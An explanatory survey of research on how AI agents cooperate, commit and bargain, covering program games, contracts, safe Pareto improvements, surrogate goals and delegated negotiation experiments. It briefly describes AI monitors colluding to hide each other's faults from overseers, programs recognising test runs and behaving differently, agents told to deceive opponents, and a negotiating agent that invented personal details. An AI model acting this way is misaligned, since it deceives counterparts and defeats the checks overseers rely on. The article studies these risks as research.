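Two companies' AI agents may know only that they share a developer, or how the other answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for every program it might be facing, instead of the other program's text. Each program adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a set threshold, called its *caution*. The researchers measure *transparency* as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program that the information removes, from 0 to 1.

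Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough with information about behaviour, and 0.07 was enough with information about code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to this set of eight programs, and there is no general proof that more information always helps.

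A theorem in the same work shows why the kind of information matters. If each player can change what their program will do without changing anything the other side sees, then observing the programs makes no new outcomes possible in equilibria without randomness. For example, testing a program on sample inputs doesn't help if the program can distinguish the tests from the real encounter and behave differently.

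Outsiders may not want the cooperation that transparency brings. Some proposals for supervising AI systems have one system check another and report any faults. If both systems would gain from mutual silence but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means hiding faults from the people who rely on the checks. This collusion may become easier as the systems learn more about each other. A designer who wants honest checks therefore has a reason to limit what they can learn, even though the same knowledge would help them trade reliably.

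### Can a neural network be read like source code?

The programs in these theories are a few lines long, but today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings called weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that giving one network another's weights as input is impractical, because it would take too much computation, the individual numbers have no clear meaning, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour.

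Source code can be hard to verify. By Rice's theorem, no method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A programmer who wants others to trust a program can keep it short and simple enough for a proof, but nobody knows how to make a large language model simple enough for one. A program that cooperates only when it can prove its opponent will cooperate would probably find no proof for a language model and defect, even if the model was going to cooperate.

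Simulation is more promising because a program can run a network without understanding it, which Cooper and colleagues give as a main advantage of simulation. In practice, the other side would need access to the complete agent, including its instructions, memory and tools. It would also need assurance that this was the agent it would later face, and that the agent could not recognise a test run. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse that access.

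Another solution is to let a network write a short program and make that program binding. The other side then has to verify only the program, not the network's reasons for writing it. This works best for decisions that a short program can handle. An agent that must haggle over many terms in ordinary language would be hard to replace with a few lines of code.

### Language models that write and read strategies

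Such an arrangement requires models that can predict what a strategic program will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right in 88.0% of cases when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and in 84.2% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. So the models were using the logic of the code and not just the names in it.

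Newer models would surely do better, but the question was also easy, because predicting how a program treats a fixed opponent is simpler than predicting how it treats a program that reads it in turn. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's does.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each program could read its opponent's code. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they saw their opponent's program and wrote a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints in their code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. Readable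 code may have prevented exploitation, but so may the agents' ability to retaliate in later matches.

#### Strategies in plain language

Glass uses written descriptions of strategies instead of code. In this game one player, the dictator, reads a document that describes the recipient's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

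The winner was "share if and only if the recipient would share with me", which is circular when two players adopt it. The model judging the strategies consistently resolved the circularity in favour of sharing. The rule doesn't require this, so the cooperation depended on the judge as well as on the strategies. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, gave the same decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, so the tendency isn't limited to one judge. Players who trusted different judges might still reach different conclusions.

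Conditional cooperators also came into conflict. One strategy refused to share with anyone who shares unconditionally, because such generosity benefits exploiters. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both punished plain selfishness, yet they took from each other every time. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which used different definitions of bullying, had the same problem.

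#### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can draft useful contracts. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, apart from a few chips for the neutral start and goal. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played on 80 boards.

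The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, they broke 32% of them when a payment fell due. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

Before the game, some pairs could also negotiate a binding contract listing the squares each would pay for. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and a program carried out the payments. In another, the agreement remained a conversation, and a model reread it at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. On boards where each player needed chips from the other, the share of games in which both reached the goal was:

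| Agreement | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Non-binding promises only | 61% |
| Contract that a program carries out | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others, roughly 2.6 per game. This was usually slightly too few to reach the goal, so the players still had to trade. Under ordinary-language contracts, they accepted only half as many further deals and often wrote that the contract meant they didn't need to trade more. An incomplete contract can therefore leave the parties worse off than having no contract if they treat it as complete.

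On boards where only one player needed help, that player earned 68% more with the program-run contract than without a contract, while the other player had no significant gain. The other player could finish alone and should have asked for something in return for helping, but in almost half of these contracts each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each board once per model, and none of the six models is recent.

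#### Four ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation. Their six agents, which included GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games with the same basic tension as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent was told to maximise its own points. In the contract and mediator conditions, every agent first proposed a contract or mediator, and a vote decided which one to use. In repeated play, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the reputation condition, agents changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent moves.

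The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more.

| Arrangement | All six agents equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 23% | not measured |
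| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each arrangement can support full cooperation in these games, but each also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects. The large differences must therefore come from how the agents behaved, and they may reflect how hard it is to see the right move. Once a well-designed contract is in force, cooperating is an agent's best move whatever the others do. With repeated play, an agent has to predict how its partner will respond, and with reputation it must also judge why a new partner defected in the past.

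Weaker models had trouble even with the simpler arrangements. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was plainly its best choice, and sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. One version of Gemini averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can transfer points between players. The experiment enforced contracts perfectly and at no charge, so their high score doesn't reflect the expense of observing the agents' moves and collecting what they owe.

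## Reducing the harm when bargaining fails: safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Contracts and readable programs can make a deal binding, but the players still have to settle on the same deal. If they insist on different ones, they may end up in a war or carrying out threats, which neither wanted. Since bargaining will sometimes fail, another approach is to make failure less harmful.

Making conflict less harmful can leave both sides worse off if it makes them more willing to risk it. In the opening section's game of Chicken, a collision gives each driver 0, and in the mixed equilibrium each holds course with probability 1/3. Suppose better bumpers raise the payoff from a collision to 1. Holding course is now less risky, so its equilibrium probability rises to 1/2. The drivers collide in one case in four instead of one in nine, and their average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.5. If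 they had kept driving as if a collision were still worth 0, the bumpers would have raised the average to 2.78.

People can't easily ignore what they know about how harmful failure would be, but they can send delegates and reward them as if failure were still as harmful as it used to be.

### The same contest without the war

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a *safe Pareto improvement* as a set of new instructions to delegates that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original ones, no matter how the delegates would have played.

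In their example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. Each commission can claim the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. Raising an army is always better, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. By default, both commissions therefore raise armies and then play a version of Chicken, in which the countries go to war if both claim the desert.

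The two governments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a double claim as if it would still lead to war. They might do this by paying each commission according to the last column of the table, where the first number in each cell is for the first country.

| Who claims the desert | Countries' payoffs by default, with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions, without armies | Commissions' scores under the new instructions |
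|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' scores match the default payoffs, so the commissions face the same problem as before and should solve it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both claim the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes don't change.

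The argument assumes that the delegates ignore any move that is worse than some other move whatever the other side does, such as going unarmed in the original game. It also assumes that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. This second assumption can fail if names affect play, as they do with focal points. For example, a commission might claim more readily when the claim doesn't involve soldiers, even if its pay is the same.

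Each government's instructions must also apply only if the other government issues matching ones. Otherwise, one country could keep its army and collect 5. The governments can impose this condition by signing a contract or by using programs that read each other's code.

### Why nobody has to agree on what is fair

Suppose each government is confident that its own commission will claim the desert and the other will yield. Each expects a payoff of 2, so neither would accept a coin toss for the desert, because the toss is worth 1 on average. Even a government without such confidence might pretend to have it to get better terms.

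Both governments can still accept the new instructions. A government that was right about the other side still gets its 2, and one that was wrong avoids a war. The governments don't need to compare their forecasts or decide who deserves the oil. However, lopsided outcomes stay just as lopsided, and the commissions make incompatible claims as often as before.

### When the players have no delegates

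Players who act for themselves will notice if bargaining failure becomes less harmful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for agreements that improve the payoffs without changing anybody's incentives, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players first write down symbolic moves. A binding agreement then determines what they actually do, and who pays whom, for each combination of symbolic moves.

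| Symbols the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Player 1 holds, player 2 yields | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Player 1 yields, player 2 holds | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

The agreement moves each of player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6. This shrinks all the differences between those payoffs in the same proportion, so player 1 has the same reasons to hold or yield as before. To produce the payoffs of 2 and 5, the players do the opposite of what they wrote, which earns them 6 and 1, and player 1 then pays 4 to player 2. Neither this agreement nor any other of its kind would benefit player 2.

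If the 6 in this game were a 5, every outcome except a collision would have a total value of 6, and no such agreement would exist. The players could still gain by selling a bet to an outsider. They would promise always to choose an outcome worth 6 in total, and to pay the outsider 24 if both write "hold". Each player would then end up with −9, the same as in a collision, but without a collision taking place. In the mixed equilibrium each player holds with probability 1/6, so both hold with probability 1/36. The bet is therefore worth 24/36, or 2/3, and selling it at that price gives each player an extra 1/3. The sale must not affect how they play, so they have to sell before making any other commitment.

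Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Safe improvements were much more common, and larger, when payments were allowed than under earlier methods. Because the payoffs were random, these results are weak evidence about how often real disputes can be improved this way.

### Programs that renegotiate

A game may allow several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which one to adopt. For example, the governments in the desert example could have replaced war with an outcome that favoured one of them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other's code.

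A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that would be wasteful, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both players.
4. If the lists overlap, both programs play their part in the best outcome they have in common, chosen by a fixed rule. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

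Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their principals in one of three slots. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and the others at 1, while the second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If the assistants renegotiate, they can at least settle on slot 3, which gives each principal 1.

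That payoff of 1 is also the floor that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee under their assumptions. A player's floor is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. Slots 1 and 2 are the efficient choices here, and the less favoured principal gets 1 in either. Offering the other side its floor is safe because it would get at least that much by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. A program can also make its list depend on the other program, and include the floor only where the two would otherwise do worse.

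The guaranteed floor protects players only from failures that are worse than surrender. If both countries in the desert example were armed and unable to disarm, each one's floor would be 0, the payoff from yielding to a claim, which is much better than the −3 from war. If a country can also end up unarmed against an army, its floor drops to −5, and the guarantee doesn't protect it from war. In the demand game, giving all 100 units to one player is efficient, so the floor is 0, no better than disagreement.

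In a territorial dispute, the fallback could be a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning as a war would. Like Powell's coin toss, the lottery works only if something stops the loser from fighting anyway.

The guarantee assumes that programs can read each other exactly, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, has since identified a flaw in one of the algorithms, which makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. A conditional offer would probably fix this, but that still needs checking. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that readable code also has a drawback, since it can make aggressive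 commitments more credible.

### Surrogate goals

The target of a threat may be able to make it harmless without a formal agreement with the threatener. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives a delegate in the hope that threats will target it instead of something the principal cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

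In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who might face death threats, comes to care strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and they make it, she is still alive. People can't easily change what they care about, but developers could build such a goal into an AI agent from the start.

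Suppose a firm demands an asset worth 200 from a shop owner's AI agent. If the agent refuses, the firm will spend 100 on advertisements that would harm the owner by 500. The owner makes the agent care as much about preventing the firm from burning 100 of its own money as about preventing the advertisements. Whichever of the two the firm threatens, the agent refuses a fifth of the time, and the firm then carries out its threat.

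| Average result | Firm threatens to advertise | Firm threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain | 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = 140 | 140 |
| Owner's loss from giving in | 0.8 × 200 = 160 | 160 |
| Owner's loss from executed threats | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | 0 |

The owner still loses the asset as often as before, but the average harm of 100 from executed threats disappears. The firm is no worse off, whereas it would lose its gain if the owner refused all threats. Baumann thinks this matters because threateners may punish targets for adopting defences that leave the threateners worse off, and the punishment would fall on what the target really values.

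If both threats offer the firm the same prospects, it has no reason to switch to the harmless one. The owner can give it a reason by making the agent take the burning of 99 as seriously as a campaign that costs 100. The firm then saves 1 whenever it carries out a threat.

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. For example, an agent that hates seeing money burned might waste effort on preventing accidental fires. Baumann suggests a goal of preventing something that almost never happens without a threat, or a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. The second option requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade.

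### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the goal of preventing others from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

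A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

- *Prompting*: they explained the surrogate goal to the model and asked it to adopt it.
- *Fine-tuning*: they trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- *Three steps*: the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
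- *Three steps with a trained translator*: they also fine-tuned the model for the translation step.

Fine-tuning and the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both worked much better than the simple prompt. The separate conversations help because the model that makes the final decision receives only an ordinary threat. If its input showed that carrying out the threat would only burn the threatener's money, it might give the threat less weight. If detection and translation were perfect, its responses to the two kinds of threat would automatically match.

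The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the models answered without reasoning first. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model more often refused to answer. The other methods had little or no effect on those scores.

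The models were already old when the results came out in April 2026. They included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned two years earlier. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models should be better at detecting and translating threats. But a more capable model may also detect more quickly that a surrogate threat is harmless, so keeping that information out of the final step could still be useful.

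The experiment covered only the target's side. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener chose between the two threats. The results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but are no evidence that real threateners would target the surrogate goal instead.

### Will the threatener believe it?

If the firm doubts that the agent cares about burned money, it will threaten to advertise. The agent still cares about that too, so the surrogate goal leaves the owner no better or worse off. The firm has good reason for doubt, because an owner might only pretend to have changed the agent. An agent that really has been changed also has a reason to hide it, since people can't threaten a goal they don't know about.

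The firm also has to believe that the agent hasn't become tougher. The owner loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat, so the owner would like it to refuse more often. If the agent refused half of these threats, the firm would gain only 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 from making one, and would go back to the advertisements.

Baumann hopes that threateners will be able to check an AI agent's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises, where others can detect a breach only afterwards. This is a weaker requirement than being able to read the agent's code in advance.

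### Will there be more threats and higher demands?

A surrogate threat can be easier to make than the original if, for example, it involves making a platinum sphere, which is legal, instead of killing somebody. An owner whose agent is easier to threaten may face more demands and lose more assets, which could outweigh the harm avoided. Baumann therefore looks for surrogate goals that make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard because the difficulty of making each threat changes with circumstances and differs between threateners.

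Safe improvements in general carry a similar risk. A party that would demand 50% of a surplus if failure meant war may demand 60% if it expects a harmless fallback. If the other side then doesn't take part, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. DiGiovanni suggests that others will take part only if doing so doesn't raise the demands they face. A rule could require each party to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. A stricter rule would require each party to make the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other would not take part. Researchers haven't settled which rule is necessary. The stricter one would make timing more important, because an agent that receives its surrogate goal before it sets its demands still has something to lose when others threaten it.

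### When no substitute fits

Some threateners would benefit from carrying out the original threat. Suppose the advertisements would also bring the firm 60 in new business. Carrying out the threat would then cost the firm only 40 overall, so it won't switch to burning 100. To get the firm to switch, the agent would have to treat the burning of 40 as seriously as the advertisements, but the owner may not know about the 60. If the agent does treat it that way and the advertisements would have brought in no business, the firm can threaten the owner at a cost of 40 instead of 100. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as one of the two main obstacles to the idea.

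A threatener may also combine the original and surrogate threats to put more pressure on the target. Baumann proposes a surrogate harm that can grow, such as a sphere that the agent dislikes more the larger it is, so that a threatener can make a larger threat without threatening the original goal.

Many disputes also give the target more options than giving in or refusing. A shop owner can respond to hostile advertisements with a campaign of their own, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is no obvious equivalent response to burned money. A threat of hostile advertisements may also draw in a third party, such as a supplier who would lose sales and might help the owner resist. Burning money would not affect the supplier, so the agent would have to work out how the supplier would have responded to the advertising threat.

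## Bargaining through delegates: what happens when AI agents negotiate for people

Surrogate goals depend on a principal's freedom to decide what a delegate cares about, and a principal can also use that freedom to get a larger share. People send delegates for more ordinary reasons too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a delegate's time may be cheaper, that the delegate may be better at the task, and that some principals want to hide who they are. They expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already hire human agents, such as housing and job search.

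### A delegate who cannot concede

Schelling observed that a negotiator with less authority can be in a stronger position. Suppose the owner of the workshop, who would accept 200, goes on a long voyage and leaves the sale to a lawyer, with written instructions to sell for at least 280 or not at all. The buyer, who would pay up to 300, can't talk the lawyer down. Buying at 280 still leaves the buyer 20 better off than walking away, so the buyer pays 280. If the owner had stayed to bargain, and the two were equally patient, they would have settled at about 250.

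Like any commitment, the instructions backfire if the buyer's limit is really 270, and they have little effect if the buyer knows the lawyer can phone the owner.

Some delegates have their own reasons to stand firm. In Schelling's example of claims after a car accident, a private driver's threat to sue is not very convincing, because the driver may never have another such claim and would rather avoid the trouble. An insurance company's threat is easier to believe, because the company will handle thousands more claims and has a reputation to protect. The driver can therefore gain by letting the company negotiate, even if its staff are no better negotiators.

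### Changing what the delegate wants

John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied this idea to how firms pay their managers. They showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else.

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each decides how many units to produce. The profit on each unit is 120 minus the two firms' total output. If the rival makes *q* units, an owner maximizes profit by making (120 − *q*)/2. When both owners do this, each makes 40 units and earns 40 per unit, for a profit of 1,600.

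Now the first owner hires a manager and pays a small percentage of a score, which is the firm's profit plus 30 for every unit sold. The manager's best reply to *q* is (150 − *q*)/2, which is 15 units more than the owner would have made. The rival can see the contract and expects the extra output, so it cuts its own. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's when the manager makes 60 units and the rival makes 30. The profit on each unit falls to 30, but because the rival has cut its output, the first firm now earns 1,800 and the rival only 900.

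The rival's owner can offer the same bonus. The table shows the two firms' profits, with the first firm's listed first. It leaves out the managers' pay, which is small.

| | Rival pays no bonus | Rival pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm pays no bonus** | 1,600, 1,600 | 900, 1,800 |
| **First firm pays the bonus** | 1,800, 900 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both owners pay the bonus. If they can also choose its size, they settle on 24 and earn 1,152 each. Customers benefit because the firms produce more.

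Fershtman and Judd found that delegation can also benefit owners when their firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. An owner gains by making the manager care less about sales. The manager then charges more, the rival raises its price too, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense.

#### Why the rival has to see the contract

If the first owner keeps the bonus secret, the rival still makes 40 units. The manager makes 55, the profit on each unit drops to 25, and the firm earns 1,375, less than the 1,600 it would have earned without the bonus. The extra output raises the firm's profit only if it leads the rival to produce less.

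An announcement alone isn't enough either. Suppose the rival believes in the bonus and cuts its output to 30. The owner could then secretly cancel the bonus, make 45 units and earn 2,025. A rival who foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement, so both firms go back to making 40.

This is a serious problem for AI agents, because a user can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds and show the other side a different version. The instructions help the user in the way Schelling described only if they can't be changed and the other side can check them, as with the programs that read each other's code.

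#### A race to choose tougher agents

A firm must choose its managers from the people available, and it has limited influence over them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that these limits are looser for AI agents, whose preferences a principal could in theory choose freely. They suggest studying a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. They warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus.

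This could happen in the workshop sale. Suppose the owner's agent regards any price up to 260 as no better than keeping the building. The agent and the buyer can then bargain only over prices from 260 to 300, and an even split gives a price of 280. But the buyer can also send an agent that sees no benefit in paying more than 240. Then no price is acceptable to both agents, and the sale fails although the two principals could share a surplus of 100.

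### Delegates who misread their principals

Shahidi and colleagues describe two reasons why an AI agent may not do exactly what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to spell out everything that matters, or the agent may misinterpret what the principal did say. Better models should reduce misinterpretation, but they can't recover a wish that the principal never expressed and may not have thought about.

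The problem is worse for some tasks than for others. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know little more than how much less the seller would accept to sell a month sooner. A buyer may care about light, noise, schools, the garden and the neighbours, and may only discover some of these preferences during the search. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could help buyers discover such preferences by noticing, for example, that they keep returning to houses near parks.

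An agent's mistakes can also affect people other than the one it represents. Hadfield and Koh explain that in a large market, prices stay roughly right despite shopping agents' errors if those errors are independent and cancel out. But if many agents share a bias, or someone manipulates them all in the same way, prices stop reflecting what people want. Shared errors seem more likely among agents than among human shoppers because a few companies' models run a large share of today's agents.

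### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 people in its San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging system. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents closed deals without asking for approval.

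Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and the same goods:

| Run | Models representing the participants | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 for everybody | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, with even odds | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with even odds | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 for everybody | No |

The participants answered a survey about all four runs before learning which run counted and that the models had differed. In run A, which had more than 500 items on offer, the agents made 186 deals for a total of just over 4,000 dollars. They made 782 deals across the four runs.

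#### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed runs, the same person completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. An item offered by Opus was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference was slightly too small to rule out chance.

Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold once through each model in the two mixed runs, and they fetched 3.64 dollars more on average when Opus sold them. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for 38. Using all four runs and accounting for the models on both sides, Anthropic estimated that Opus raised the price by 2.68 dollars as a seller and lowered it by 2.45 dollars as a buyer. Each effect is more than a tenth of the average price of 20.05 dollars. The estimates could be somewhat too high, because people were assigned models at random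 but the deals that took place were not random, and Opus may have been better at finding promising partners.

The two price effects nearly cancel out, so if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated average price changes by only about 23 cents. Much of what a person gains from a stronger agent is therefore a loss to the person on the other side. The extra deals may benefit everybody if Opus found trades that Haiku missed, but Opus may just have reached the best trades first.

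#### What the participants noticed

People rated each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That difference could also be due to chance, though with only 28 people, it would be hard to detect anything but a strong preference.

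These people saw all four sets of results. In a real market they would see only one, so they would be even less likely to notice that a better agent could have got them more.

#### Aggressive instructions

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to open with low offers and bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also set asking prices about 26 dollars higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about 1 dollar and could have been chance.

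The result is weaker than it looks, because people chose their own instructions and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't contradict Schelling. The lawyer in the earlier example could not accept less than 280, and the buyer knew it, whereas an agent told to "negotiate hard" can still concede, and its opponent has no proof that it won't.

The short interviews left other gaps. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had. Another, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, invented details about moving into a new home, though the visit still went ahead. Most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but they all worked for the company that makes the agents.

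### Project Swap

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), measured more directly how well agents understood their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and arranged swaps with one another. There were 201 participants, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*.

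Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. For any two of the books, the agent agreed with its principal about which was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents' limited knowledge of their principals was still the main reason the market fell short. The agents traded well given what they knew. The car-selling agents described earlier had a different problem, because they were shown the other side's preferences and failed to use them.

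Anthropic also reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. It told some agents to be "ruthless" and others to make sure everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

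Here Anthropic chose the instructions, so the small effect is better evidence than the null result in Project Deal. However, the score used Claude's own ranking of the books, so it measures whether agents got what they thought their principals wanted. When an agent has misjudged its principal's taste, better bargaining gets that person more of the wrong books, so the benefit to participants from a stronger model was probably less than 0.12.

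### A tournament of instructions

A much larger experiment found big differences between instructions, which is odd if they matter so little. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, but the lease and job offer covered several terms, so agents could gain by trading concessions. The paper reports over 120,000 negotiations, while NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* puts Vaccaro's total at more than 180,000.

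Another language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and for *dominance* (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). The results depended on whether failed negotiations counted:

| | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warm agents | Reached more deals, and earned more when there were several terms | Earned less |
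| Dominant agents | No significant advantage | Earned more, but left less for both sides to share |

Warm agents did well because they rarely left without a deal, much as a player in Chicken gains by avoiding collisions. The language models they negotiated against also rated the experience more highly, and people who negotiated with the agents gave broadly similar ratings.

The agent with the best combined results prepared before it bargained. Its instructions made it write out its goals, the value of each term, its acceptable price range and its opponent's likely priorities, compare several plans, and keep all of this hidden from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created and the 93rd for the value it took for itself, and opponents rated it among the highest.

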